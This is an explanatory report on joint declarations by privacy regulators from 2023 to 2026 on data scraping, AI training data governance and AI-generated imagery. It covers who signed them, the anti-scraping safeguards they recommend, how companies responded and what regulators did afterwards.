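# Joint declarations by privacy regulators on data scraping and AI, 2023 to 2026

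## What are the joint declarations, and who signed them?

Between August 2023 and September 2025, privacy regulators from several continents published joint texts on data scraping, which is the automated copying of people's data from websites, and on the use of personal data in artificial intelligence. The texts do not create law. Twelve regulators signed the earliest text, a statement on data scraping, and sixteen signed its follow-up in October 2024. Five regulators signed a declaration on data governance for AI in Paris in February 2025, and twenty signed the same declaration in Seoul that September. In total, thirty regulators have signed at least one of the texts.

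### Regulators, personal data and scraping

A privacy regulator, or data protection authority, is the public body that supervises a country's or territory's privacy law. It handles complaints, investigates companies, publishes guidance on the law and, in many places, can impose fines. Some very small territories have their own regulators, and those of Jersey and Guernsey, islands in the English Channel, signed alongside the regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom.

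Personal data (some laws call it personal information) is information about an identified or identifiable person. It includes names, phone numbers, photographs, job histories, and comments posted under a nickname if someone can work out who wrote them. The information does not have to be secret, so a profile that anyone can read still counts. The regulators begin their *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) by stating that, in most jurisdictions, privacy law still covers publicly accessible personal data. However, recent privacy laws in US states broadly exclude publicly available information, as lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati pointed out on the firm's blog, WSGR Data Advisor.

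Data scraping is the automated extraction of data from websites. A program opens one page after another and copies what it finds. Anyone could read these pages individually, but a file of several million profiles has uses that one profile does not. The 2023 signatories had seen reports of scraped data being used for phishing and other targeted attacks, identity fraud, facial recognition databases, intelligence gathering by foreign governments, and spam. They also described a loss of control, because people who delete a social media account cannot delete the copies that scrapers already hold. Neither scraping statement covers search engines' indexing of the web or the scraping of data that is not about people.

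Three roles recur in the declarations. The host is the social media company or other website operator whose pages contain the data, the scraper extracts the data, and the AI developer trains a model on it. A single company can play all three roles, since a social network may host its users' posts, scrape other sites and train a model on all of that data.

Many privacy laws require a company to have a lawful basis, meaning a recognised legal ground, before it uses personal data. The most familiar basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which exists in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and some other laws and doesn't require the person's agreement. To rely on it, the company must have a genuine purpose, need the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the person's rights. A scraper that copies millions of profiles can't realistically ask each person first,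 so whether it can do so lawfully depends largely on whether a basis other than consent is available.

### What legal force a joint statement has

A joint statement is a text that some regulators choose to publish together. By itself, it gives them no new power over a company.

The signatories of both scraping statements were members of the International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group, which regulators join voluntarily. The group is part of the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), a worldwide forum of privacy regulators with more than 130 accredited authorities, according to its *Participation in the Assembly* page. The GPA as a whole adopted neither statement. The Paris declaration had a different origin. Regulators signed it at an event that the French and South Korean regulators organised and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, hosted, according to the Irish Data Protection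 Commission's *Data protection authorities sign joint declaration on AI* (2025). The Seoul signing took place on the sidelines of a GPA conference.

A GPA resolution has a wider mandate than a joint statement because the assembly's members adopt it at their annual conference. In Seoul, they unanimously passed one on the use of personal data to train AI models, according to *Promote the Development of AI* (2025) by Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD. These resolutions are no more binding on companies than joint statements are. For example, *AI and Education*, by France's regulator, the CNIL, says that a later resolution on AI in schools "encourages" the education sector to address the risks.

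Regulatory guidelines are closer to law. Regulators use them to explain how they interpret the statutes they enforce, as do bodies such as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. A court may disagree with that interpretation, but a company that departs from the guidelines knows what the regulator is likely to argue against it.

Only a binding decision directly changes a company's legal position. In such a decision, the regulator applies the law to a named company and can fine it or order it to do something, subject to appeal. In November 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million, partly for failing to take adequate measures against scraping on Facebook.

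That fine came nine months before the 2023 text, which its signatories now call the initial statement, and concerned the same duty that the statement describes. The signatories explained that they phrased their expectations with "should", but that many of these expectations "are explicit statutory requirements in particular jurisdictions", or courts and regulators may interpret them that way. The initial statement is not binding, but a host that ignores it may well break national law. The *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) added that hosts without adequate safeguards could face enforcement action.

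### The four signings

| Text | Date | Signatories | Addressed to | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial statement | 24 August 2023 | 12 | Social media companies and other hosts, with advice for their users | Protecting users' data from unlawful scraping |
| Concluding statement | 28 October 2024 | 16 | Hosts of every size, and companies that train AI on scraped data or their own users' data | The same, plus scraping that hosts permit, and AI training |
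| Paris declaration | 11 February 2025 | 5 | The signatories themselves | Data governance for AI, including lawful grounds for training |
| Seoul signing | 17 September 2025 | 20 | The signatories themselves | The Paris text again |

Official releases disagree with two of these numbers. For October 2024, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) refers to the commissioner and counterparts from "16 other" authorities, which makes seventeen. The Hong Kong release, the PCPD's *Data Scraping on Social Media Raises Concerns* (2024), has the regulator acting with fifteen others, which makes sixteen. The concluding statement settles it: a footnote names sixteen authorities, and sixteen officials signed. The Canadian "other" looks like a slip. (The number for the initial statement also depends on when one counts. Twelve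 regulators published it, two more endorsed it later, and by October 2024 all sixteen stood behind both texts.)

The Seoul declaration has twenty signatories. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner counted nineteen, leaving out the Netherlands, which appears in Hong Kong's list and in the list of twenty in the CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025). The trade publication MLex's *Global AI data protection framework grows signatory numbers to 20* (2025) also includes the Netherlands and reports that fifteen newcomers joined the original five.

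The initial statement, from 2023, is about hosts' duty to protect users from third parties who scrape, though people often describe it as a warning about AI training. It does not mention AI; the closest it comes is a line about facial recognition databases. The signatories sent it directly to Alphabet (YouTube), ByteDance (TikTok), Meta (Facebook), Microsoft (LinkedIn), Sina (Weibo) and X. Several of these companies also develop AI, but the signatories wrote to them as operators of those platforms.

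The declarations first addressed AI training in the concluding statement of October 2024. The signatories had already asked the social media companies, during their talks, about the companies' own scraping and their use of scraped data to train large language models. In the statement, they reminded these companies, and others that train AI on such data, that privacy law applies to them too. The passage is short, and the regulators noted that neither statement is "primarily directed at data scrapers". Neither was therefore aimed mainly at AI developers that scrape the web but host no user profiles, though the regulators did tell anyone engaged in scraping to comply with the law.

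The Paris declaration, formally the *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), contains five commitments by the regulators themselves. The first is to develop a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for AI training. The text that the twenty regulators signed in Seoul, dated 17 September 2025, repeats the Paris wording.

### Who is on the lists, and who is missing

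Twelve regulators signed the initial statement: those of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The regulators of Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain brought the number to sixteen. The five signatories in Paris were the regulators of Australia, France, Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Fifteen more regulators joined them in Seoul, from Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Hong Kong, Italy, Luxembourg, Macao, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

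Six of the thirty regulators have signed both a scraping statement and the AI declaration. Only Australia and the United Kingdom signed all four times. Canada, Hong Kong and New Zealand signed every time except in Paris, and Spain signed the concluding scraping statement and then the AI declaration in Seoul. The other ten scraping signatories never signed the declaration, and fourteen of the twenty regulators that signed it in Seoul never signed a scraping statement.

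The signatories also come from different regions. No regulator from an EU member state signed the scraping statement in 2023 (Norway applies the GDPR but is outside the EU), and only Spain's signed in 2024. In Seoul, thirteen of the twenty signatories were EU regulators. Latin America and Africa had four signatories between them on scraping but none in Seoul.

France, Ireland and South Korea signed the AI declaration as drafters or hosts, but they signed neither scraping statement. Indifference to scraping probably doesn't explain the French and Irish absences. France's CNIL had already fined Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from scraped photographs, and the Irish regulator had imposed the €265 million fine on Meta. Volunteers within one working group produced the scraping statements, so a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. Ireland's absence still matters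 somewhat in practice, because its regulator leads GDPR supervision of several of the companies that received the initial statement.

No US agency signed any of the texts, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection nationally, and the California Privacy Protection Agency were both accredited GPA members in 2023 and could have taken part. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor thought the reason was "likely" the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, because free-speech concerns about scraping are also why state privacy laws exclude publicly available information. They cited no statement from either agency, but their explanation is plausible for a text whose central claim is that public data remains protected. However, more than a hundred other GPA members also did not sign in 2023, for reasons that need not involve the First Amendment. US agencies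 were also missing from the 61 signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), about fake images of real people, which the same working group coordinated in February 2026. Either free-speech law also keeps the agencies from signing statements on topics other than scraping, or they have another reason.

### The officials, and what has become of their offices

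Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, signed both scraping statements. So did Ada Chung Lai-ling, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data and a co-chair of the enforcement working group, and Stephen Bonner, a deputy commissioner at the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Deputy Commissioner Elizabeth Hampton signed for Australia in 2023, and Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind did so in 2024.

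Kind also signed in Paris. The other four signatories are Marie-Laure Denis, president of the CNIL; Haksoo Ko, chairperson of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission; John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner; and Dale Sunderland, a data protection commissioner in Ireland. All five were at the Seoul ceremony.

Two of the five have since left their posts. Kyung Hee Song had replaced Ko by February 2026 and was still chairing the Korean commission that summer, according to PIPC (2026). Edwards resigned in June 2026, as the ICO (2026) confirmed. He had stepped back from the post in February during a workplace investigation. Denis and Sunderland were still in office when their authorities signed the February 2026 statement on AI imagery. The GPA's members elected Dufresne as their chair in Seoul for a two-year term, and he wrote to them as chair in the Global Privacy Assembly's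 *Newsletter* (2026). Brent Homan, who signed the concluding statement for Guernsey, attended the GPA's Brussels conference in November 2026 as a member of its executive committee, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

Some of the institutions have also been replaced. On 30 September 2026 a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the existing powers to protect personal data, as the British government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In Monaco, a new authority has replaced the commission that signed in 2024. Josefina Román Vergara signed both scraping statements for Mexico's INAI, an autonomous institute for transparency and data protection that no longer exists. In February 2026 a data protection unit inside a government ministry, the Anti-Corruption and Good Government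 Secretariat, signed the imagery statement for Mexico without naming an official.

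## What do the scraping statements ask of websites, and what did the companies answer?

In both scraping statements, the regulators ask hosts to protect their users' personal data from people who copy it unlawfully, even when the data is on public pages. They recommend seven kinds of safeguard and expect hosts to combine several. The social media companies answered that they already used many of these safeguards but found it hard to tell scrapers from ordinary users. The regulators published only a joint summary of the answers, and the individual replies do not appear to be public.

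### Why hosts have to protect public data

Scraping makes all five harms listed in the initial statement, from identity fraud to spam, easier to inflict. A fraudster with a person's scraped name, employer and photograph can apply for a loan or open a fake account in that person's name, and can fill any gaps with data from other sites. Someone who made a profile public so that old colleagues could find it probably didn't expect it to be used this way.

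The regulators acknowledge that scrapers must obey privacy law, but they also hold the websites that host the data responsible. Many privacy laws require a company to secure the personal data it holds, and the regulators apply this requirement to public pages as well as private ones. Hosts must give more sensitive data more protection.

They also claim that mass scraping "can constitute a reportable data breach in many jurisdictions", meaning a security failure that a company must disclose to the regulator and, often, to the people affected. The Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance (MUSA), an association several companies formed to resist scraping, disagrees. *Safeguarding User Data* (2023), MUSA's article for the British trade body techUK, defines unauthorised scraping as automated collection that violates a platform's terms of service. It argues that such scraping doesn't breach the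 platform's security, because the scraper takes only what users show to other users or unwittingly give access to through their accounts.

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised access to personal data. It isn't obvious that a program breaches security by reading a page open to everyone. The case is stronger when a scraper abuses a search tool to find out which name belongs to which phone number. The regulators say only that scraping "can" be a breach, which is consistent with treating the two cases differently.

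### The seven safeguards

The regulators first say that a host should make a team, or particular employees, responsible for dealing with scraping. Otherwise, engineers may launch a new search tool before anyone has asked how a scraper could abuse it. Meta described one way to prevent this in *Protecting user data through source code analysis* (2025). Its software scans the company's code for weaknesses that scrapers could exploit, so developers can fix them before launch.

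Rate limiting caps how many profiles one account can view in an hour or a day. It catches accounts that view profiles much faster than a person would. Scrapers get around it by staying just under the cap and spreading the work over many accounts.

Hosts should also watch how quickly a new account starts looking for other users. Most newcomers look up a few friends, whereas an account created for scraping may search for many people right away. To avoid detection, a scraper can leave the account idle for some weeks first or buy an old one.

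The regulators suggest detecting bots (programs that imitate users) by looking for suspicious patterns, such as the same login appearing in several places within a short time. This is a sign that one operator is running several machines. The operator can avoid the pattern by giving each machine its own account and a plausible, steady location.

The regulators recommend that websites use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and block the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that scraping comes from. But scrapers can pay people to solve the puzzles, or have AI do it, and can route their requests through thousands of household connections. A website that blocks those addresses may lock out real users.

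Legal action includes letters demanding that a scraper stop and delete the data, and lawsuits if it refuses. This works only if the host can identify the scraper and a court has jurisdiction over it, and even then the host may lose. Meta lost a US case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because the court found that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages without logging in. US case law is diverging from the regulators' approach, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Scraping Battles*.

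Finally, the statements ask hosts to notify regulators and the affected people wherever the law treats the scraping as a breach. A notice comes after the copying, so it can only limit the damage. A host won't send one if it never noticed the scraping or if it shares MUSA's view of what a breach is.

Some of these safeguards collect personal data, because a host has to track how its users behave to spot bots. The regulators warned that this tracking must also comply with privacy law. MLex's *Data Privacy & Security* describes a proposed US class action alleging that LinkedIn's anti-scraping mechanisms collected more personal information than necessary, without users' consent.

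### Why slow scraping gets through

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a social network lets each account view 500 profiles a day and someone wants to scrape one million. One account would take 1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A thousand accounts could view 500,000 profiles a day and finish in two days. If the network cut the limit to 50, one account would take almost 55 years, but a thousand accounts would take only 20 days.

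At 50 views a day, each account looks much like a recruiter at work. A stricter limit would hinder recruiters and only delay the scraper, who can open more accounts. Even if the network closed each fake account after 500 views, 2,000 accounts would be enough to scrape all one million profiles. LinkedIn faces a similar problem. In a lawsuit against a company called ProAPIs, it complained that each fake account can sometimes scrape "hundreds of profiles, if not more", as Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data* reported.

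The regulators conceded in the concluding statement that no measure is certain to stop all unlawful scraping, because "sophisticated low-volume scraping can often resemble user activity". They maintained that a changing combination of safeguards can be particularly effective against mass scraping. However, a mass scrape can be spread across a thousand low-volume accounts, so the concession also applies to some mass scraping. Patterns across the accounts may reveal such an operation. For example, the accounts might share a registration date, or divide up a list of names so that no two view the same profile. A host can detect these patterns only by comparing accounts, which a limit on each account doesn't do.

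### The talks with the companies

Michael Maguire, a director at the Canadian regulator, said in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter May 2024* (2024) that the initiative grew out of two closed enforcement working group meetings proposed by the Australian and Hong Kong regulators. Canada and Australia then led the subgroup that drafted the text.

The signatories invited the six companies that received the statement in August 2023 to show within a month how they complied. They said they would share the responses among themselves and might publish them. The law firm Bird & Bird called the deadline "very tight".

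Canada led the exchanges, which went on for months in writing and in online meetings. Five of the six companies took part, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), which does not name the sixth. MUSA also approached the regulators to offer its view, as did a commercial scraping company, also unnamed, which described its efforts to collect public data lawfully.

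In April 2024 MUSA's lawyer, David Patariu, joined the Canadian, Australian, British and Guernsey regulators on a conference panel in Washington. Patariu argued that scrapers victimise social media companies and are hard to distinguish from users. One Canadian regulator said she had never thought about the problem that way, according to *MUSA+IEWG Panel at the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024 (GPS24)* (2024), an account by Patariu's law firm, Venable. Swift (2024) reported in *Meta, TikTok, other platforms cooperating with anti-scraping initiative, regulators say* that the regulators were by then "generally pleased" with the companies' response.

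The concluding statement reports the companies' answers without company names. The companies "generally confirmed" that they used many of the recommended measures. They also described some that the regulators had not listed, such as random account URLs, which prevent scrapers from guessing the next profile's address, and randomly varied page designs, which disrupt programs that rely on each item being in a fixed place. The difficulties they reported included increasingly skilled scrapers and the need to keep their sites easy to use.

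This is weak evidence of compliance. The regulators reported no tests of the safeguards and no figures on how much scraping the safeguards stopped, although in 2023 they had asked hosts to stress-test their controls and collect such figures. The measures that the companies confirmed include teams responsible for scraping controls, rate limits, checks on new accounts, bot detection and legal action, but not breach notices. The regulators said the list was incomplete, so the omission may mean nothing, but breach notices are the only safeguard whose premise MUSA disputes.

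The Canadian regulator's award entry describes the exercise as "soft enforcement", which needs fewer resources than an investigation. In the concluding statement, the signatories thanked the companies for their openness, which had let the regulators develop their expectations without formal enforcement action. Privacy Laws & Business' *16 global DPAs tell social media companies to be mindful* (2024) took this to mean that no such action was now needed. The regulators' wording is narrower. They described how they had developed their expectations and did not say that any company had met them.

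### What the concluding statement added

The companies reported that scrapers now use AI to run bots that behave like real users, and that the companies also use AI to find those bots. The regulators therefore describe AI as both a threat and part of the solution. It isn't clear which side gains more from it. In Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn's War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter*, the consultant Sotiris Spyrou said one person can now run a scraping operation that would have needed a team of engineers five years earlier.

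Small companies have the same duty as large ones. The regulators suggest cheaper tools, such as bot detection, rate limits and CAPTCHAs, and note that a small firm can hire a specialist but stays responsible for the result. They also say a host should limit how much personal data it makes public, and how sensitive that data is, to what it can adequately protect. For a small forum or membership directory that can't afford good defences, this means publishing less.

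Several companies disclosed that they permit some scraping or bulk collection for commercial reasons, usually through their terms and conditions. These terms generally require the other party to comply with applicable law. The regulators replied that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful. The company also needs a lawful basis for giving access to the data, must tell users what it allows, and must obtain their consent where the law requires it.

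A general promise to obey the law isn't enough either. The contract could specify which data the other party may take, for what purposes, and what happens if it breaks the terms. The host should then monitor and enforce those limits. This is demanding because the companies had just told the regulators that they have difficulty determining what others do with the data. For example, a host can count the profiles a marketing firm downloads but can't easily see whether the firm later resells them.

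Where large-scale access is lawful, the regulators recommend that websites provide it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The host issues credentials to each API user, so it knows who is making each request, can log every request and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, but it can't use these measures to control the data after it leaves the host's systems.

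Researchers get no general exemption. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks to society, and some companies give access voluntarily. The regulators acknowledged that this research is valuable but pointed out that not every privacy law treats research or the public interest as a lawful basis, or as an exception to consent. A company may therefore be allowed to share a dataset with a university in one country but not in another.

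### Do the statements burden the wrong party?

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a columnist for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, objected in *A view from DC* that the regulators warned websites in 2023 but gave scrapers no comparable warning. He took this as a sign of how little data protection law can do about scraping directly, because public data almost always has weaker protection than private data. He added that the large platforms had already adopted most of the recommended safeguards in their own interest, and scraping had continued anyway. MUSA made a similar complaint and concluded that regulators should turn their attention to scrapers and the marketplaces that sell scraped data.

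The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have a good reply in *The Great Scrape* (2025). Companies promise in their privacy notices to control who receives their users' data, and the professors argue that these promises are hollow if any scraper can take it. They compare weak protection to leaving the back door open, and think that hosts too often do very little. A survey that MUSA itself cited in 2023 partly supports them. Nearly 90% of the experts surveyed thought it important to prevent unauthorised scraping, but only 42% had an established strategy for it.

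Regulators can act against both the websites that host personal data and the scrapers that take it. Grenfieth de Jesus Sierra Cadena, of the Colombian regulator, argued in the Global Privacy Assembly's May 2024 newsletter that both the careless company and the person who secretly extracts the data should face sanctions. Hosts are easier to find than scrapers, many of whom are anonymous or abroad, which is a sound reason to start with hosts. But starting there doesn't help people whose data has already been scraped, and for them Zweifel-Keegan's objection still applies.

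The statements may also give large platforms a respectable reason to shut out researchers, journalists and competitors. Solove and Hartzog share this worry, even though they want hosts to do more. They warn that tight restrictions would turn the internet into a set of "walled gardens" and take away a tool for holding companies and governments to account. They also observe that some of the companies that scrape the most are among the strongest opponents of being scraped. Meta once hired a company to scrape for it and later sued that company for scraping Meta. LinkedIn fights scrapers in court, but reserves the right in its privacy policy to train AI on its members' data. Blocking scrapers therefore protects both the members and LinkedIn's exclusive use of what they wrote.

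The regulators reply that they object only to unlawful scraping, and that a host can let others in through an API. This is only a partial answer, because a CAPTCHA stops a journalist's program as readily as a spammer's, and the statements don't require hosts to offer an API or treat rivals fairly. The host still decides who gets access, except where a law such as the Digital Services Act requires the host to give it. Solove and Hartzog instead propose a legal test of whether a particular act of scraping serves the public interest. That test would protect researchers better, but someone would have to apply it case by case, which a rate limit can't do.

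### The Facebook fine in Ireland

In the concluding statement, the signatories promised further work on scraping, including joint enforcement. But the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) listed no scraping project in the group's plan for the following year. In any case, only national regulators can penalise a host, as Ireland's did with Meta.

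The Irish case began after someone uploaded a collated set of data on more than 500 million Facebook users to an online forum, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Meta vs DPC over data-scraping breach* (2023). In November 2022, the Irish regulator found that Meta had violated Articles 25(1) and 25(2) of the GDPR (Solicitors Journal, *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd vs The Data Protection Commissioner*). These articles require a company to build data protection into its products and to choose default settings that limit how much data others can access. The €265 million in fines therefore supports the regulators' view that hosts must guard against scraping, but it doesn't settle whether scraping is a breach, which the GDPR covers in other articles.

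The law firm William Fry advised in 2023 that the initial statement had no legal impact on European businesses because neither the Irish regulator nor the European Data Protection Board had signed it. But Meta's duty came from the GDPR and did not depend on who signed the statement.

Meta challenged the decision, arguing that the regulator had made procedural errors and misread the GDPR. In May 2024 the Irish High Court put the case on hold until the EU's top court had ruled on a related WhatsApp fine, and the Facebook fine could not take legal effect in the meantime. Silicon Republic reported that Meta had by then made the changes the regulator ordered, to the regulator's satisfaction. In March 2025, more than two years after the fine, the Court of Appeal overturned the delay and ordered the challenge to go ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead,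 Court of Appeal rules* (2025). The law firm McCann FitzGerald explained in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission* that the judges considered it important for challenges to public bodies' decisions to move quickly.

Ireland's regulator is usually slow to collect fines. By late 2024 it had collected only €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion it had imposed over five years, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta takes Ireland's data watchdog to court over fine for breach*. In the Facebook case, the order to change the product took effect long before the fine did.

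## What did the Paris declaration commit the regulators to, and what followed?

In February 2025 five privacy regulators promised to work together on how privacy law applies to AI, starting with the legal grounds for training a model. They set no deadline. Some of them have since acted on the subjects they listed, but little evidence suggests they did so because of the declaration. In 2026 regulators issued further joint texts on fake images and AI agents.

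### The Paris event

According to CNIL's *Data governance and AI* (2025), the five regulators signed their declaration at a side event of the AI Action Summit, which ran in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025. They signed only for their own offices. The summit's own declaration is a separate document, which came from governments.

The regulators gave five reasons why AI makes the use of personal data hard to supervise. Organisations use AI in fields as different as health care, policing and recruitment. Many companies in many countries contribute to a single system. The systems need vast amounts of data and process it in ways that are hard to control or explain, and the technology changes quickly.

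The number of organizations involved makes it hard to complain. Suppose one company compiles a dataset of web pages, a second trains a model on it, a third offers the model for download, and a hospital abroad uses it to answer patients' questions. Someone who finds that the model reveals their home address may not know which of the four to contact, and each may answer to a different regulator.

The five also wrote that discrimination, misinformation and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) are "often caused by the inappropriate processing of data". This is plausible for discrimination, because a model can learn it from skewed records, but less convincing for hallucination, because a model trained only on accurate and lawfully obtained data can still produce false statements.

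The regulators concluded that citizens and businesses need legal certainty, but that the rules should be flexible enough for innovation. These aims conflict to some extent, because a company can predict how a regulator will apply a fixed rule more easily than a flexible one.

### The five commitments and what came of them

The *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* set out what the regulators would do themselves, whereas in the scraping statements they told websites what to do. It gave innovation as much weight as privacy and did not mention investigations or fines. It also set no budget or measure of success, so it would be hard to show that the regulators had broken a promise.

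The regulators' first commitment was to develop a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for AI training. They would consider the developer's purpose, the kind of data, what people reasonably expect, and how the developer reduces the risks. But they promised this only for "our respective jurisdictions", so they can understand each other's rules without adopting the same ones.

Australia's regulator did the most closely related work. Seven months after the Paris declaration, it submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which concerns AI training. The timing makes a link with the declaration plausible, but the assembly's members were already interested in the subject, having adopted a resolution on generative AI in 2023.

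Ireland's Data Protection Commission acted on a narrower question, whether companies may train their models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools can reach. AI agents carry out tasks through other services, for example by reading and answering someone's email. Several technology companies had planned such training but have now committed not to do it, according to the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The commission had told them that it violates the GDPR. The statement mentions cooperation with other European regulators but not the Paris declaration.

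The second commitment concerns "proportionate safety measures" based on scientific evidence and suited to the particular use of AI, but the regulators named none. Human oversight is one candidate, and France's CNIL co-sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explained in *GPA 2025* (2025) that the resolution aimed to align members' approaches to oversight. The five regulators that signed in Paris had promised this kind of shared understanding, but Canada's regulator, which was not one of them, submitted the resolution for an existing GPA working group on AI.

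The regulators also promised to monitor AI's technical and social effects, drawing on outside expertise "when possible". South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has a council of officials and outside experts for this purpose. In September 2026 the council heard from Kim Byung-pil, a KAIST professor who had surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. Their AI agents usually needed a person's approval before making a payment, changing personal data or sending it outside the organisation. Eight organisations were unsure who would be legally responsible when several companies were involved, and seven were concerned about how much of a user's authority an agent could take over. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"* that the PIPC plans to use the findings in a guide due by the end of 2026.

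The fourth commitment was to reduce legal uncertainty and "secure space for innovation", possibly through regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product, such as a diagnostic model that uses real patient records, for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company can find out how the law applies before it launches the product, while the regulator sees how the product works.

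South Korea went further than a sandbox and changed its law in August 2026, when its parliament passed an exception that lets developers use lawfully collected personal data for AI (이, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과*). It takes effect on 9 March 2027. Under draft rules that the PIPC published in November, developers would have to put someone in charge of the data and delete it once they no longer need it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*). 방 (2026) reported in July, in *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*, that the PIPC was also planning a support scheme for developers who are unsure what the law allows.

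All of this closely fits the fourth commitment, but South Korea had domestic reasons for it. According to *개보위, AI 시대 개인정보 청사진 공개…위험비례 규제로 전환* (서, 2026), the government's privacy plan for 2027 to 2029, which includes wider use of personal data for AI training, responds to growing demand for data and large personal data leaks.

Finally, the regulators promised to work more closely with competition, consumer protection and intellectual property authorities. The same training dataset can concern all of them, because it may contain personal data and copyrighted books, and may give the company that controls it an advantage over its rivals. Much of this promise was old, as the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* lists resolutions on cooperation with consumer authorities from 2017 and 2018, and one from 2019 that added competition authorities. Cooperation with intellectual property authorities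 is newer, and no resolution up to 2025 mentions intellectual property in its title.

The EDPB, to which the French and Irish regulators belong, has since worked on guidelines about how privacy and competition law interact. It has also called for a legal basis for different kinds of regulators to share information, according to the news headlines published with the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. A promise to cooperate can have only a limited effect if regulators need new legislation before they can share case files.

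### Does the declaration soften enforcement?

A regulator that promises to make room for innovation may become reluctant to punish the companies it is helping, for example by fining a start-up whose product it supervised in a sandbox. The declaration gives some grounds for this worry, because the signatories stressed flexibility and support for companies and left out enforcement. Businesses also like regulators to agree on a common approach. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, used the Seoul conference to launch a report on "smart implementation" of privacy laws, according to GSMA's *Reflections from the 47th Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul*.

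Regulators reply that privacy and innovation support each other. Kyung Hee Song, the PIPC's chairperson, said that innovation cannot last without trust, according to 뉴스토마토's *제6회 '개인정보 보호의 날'…개보위 "신뢰 기반 AI 혁신 이끈다"* (2026). Brent Homan, Guernsey's commissioner, argued at a European Commission meeting that data protection can give businesses a competitive advantage, Guernsey Press reported.

These arguments mainly concern what is good for business. Kim's recommendations show more clearly how legal certainty could protect people. He wants guidance to specify which tasks an agent may do without approval, how long it may keep its records, and how the companies involved divide responsibility. If an agent then sent someone's data to the wrong place, that person would have a better idea of whom to hold responsible.

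But whether certainty protects people depends on what the regulator decides. The Irish regulator told companies clearly that they could not train AI on private messages, which also protects people who write to an agent's user without knowing about the agent. South Korea's exception gives developers clarity too, but it lets them use more personal data, subject to safeguards. Both fit the Paris declaration, because its signatories did not say how regulators should resolve doubtful cases.

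The Irish example also shows that a regulator can set a firm limit without a fine. But the regulator didn't name the companies, so users can't tell which companies made the promise. The regulator said it would take further action where necessary.

### From five signatories to twenty

When the twenty regulators signed the unchanged text in Seoul, they neither added a timetable nor reported on what the first five had done in the previous seven months. According to CNIL, the signatories hoped that "more like-minded" regulators would join them.

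EU regulators already coordinate through the EDPB, so for them the declaration mainly adds a link to regulators elsewhere, such as those of Canada, Hong Kong and South Korea. But a larger group has more national laws to reconcile. Keeping the old text probably made the declaration easier to sign, but it also left out newer subjects. The declaration doesn't mention AI agents, although GSMA described a strong focus on them at the conference.

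### The 2026 statement on AI-generated imagery

In February 2026, regulators returned to telling companies what to do with the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. It concerns AI systems that generate realistic images or videos, including sexual ones, of real people without their knowledge and consent. The signatories were particularly worried about image generators built into social media platforms and about harm to children.

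They addressed every organisation that develops or uses such systems and set out four expectations:

- prevent misuse of personal data and the creation of harmful material, such as sexual images made without consent;
- be open about what the system can do, which uses are acceptable, and what happens to people who misuse it;
- give people an effective way to have harmful images of themselves removed, and respond quickly;
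- add stronger safeguards for children, with information that suits their age.

The safeguards in the scraping statements would do little against this kind of abuse. Rate limits slow down mass downloading, but a person making a fake image may need only one photograph. The company that runs the image generator is better placed to prevent the harm, for instance by refusing requests to undress someone in a photograph.

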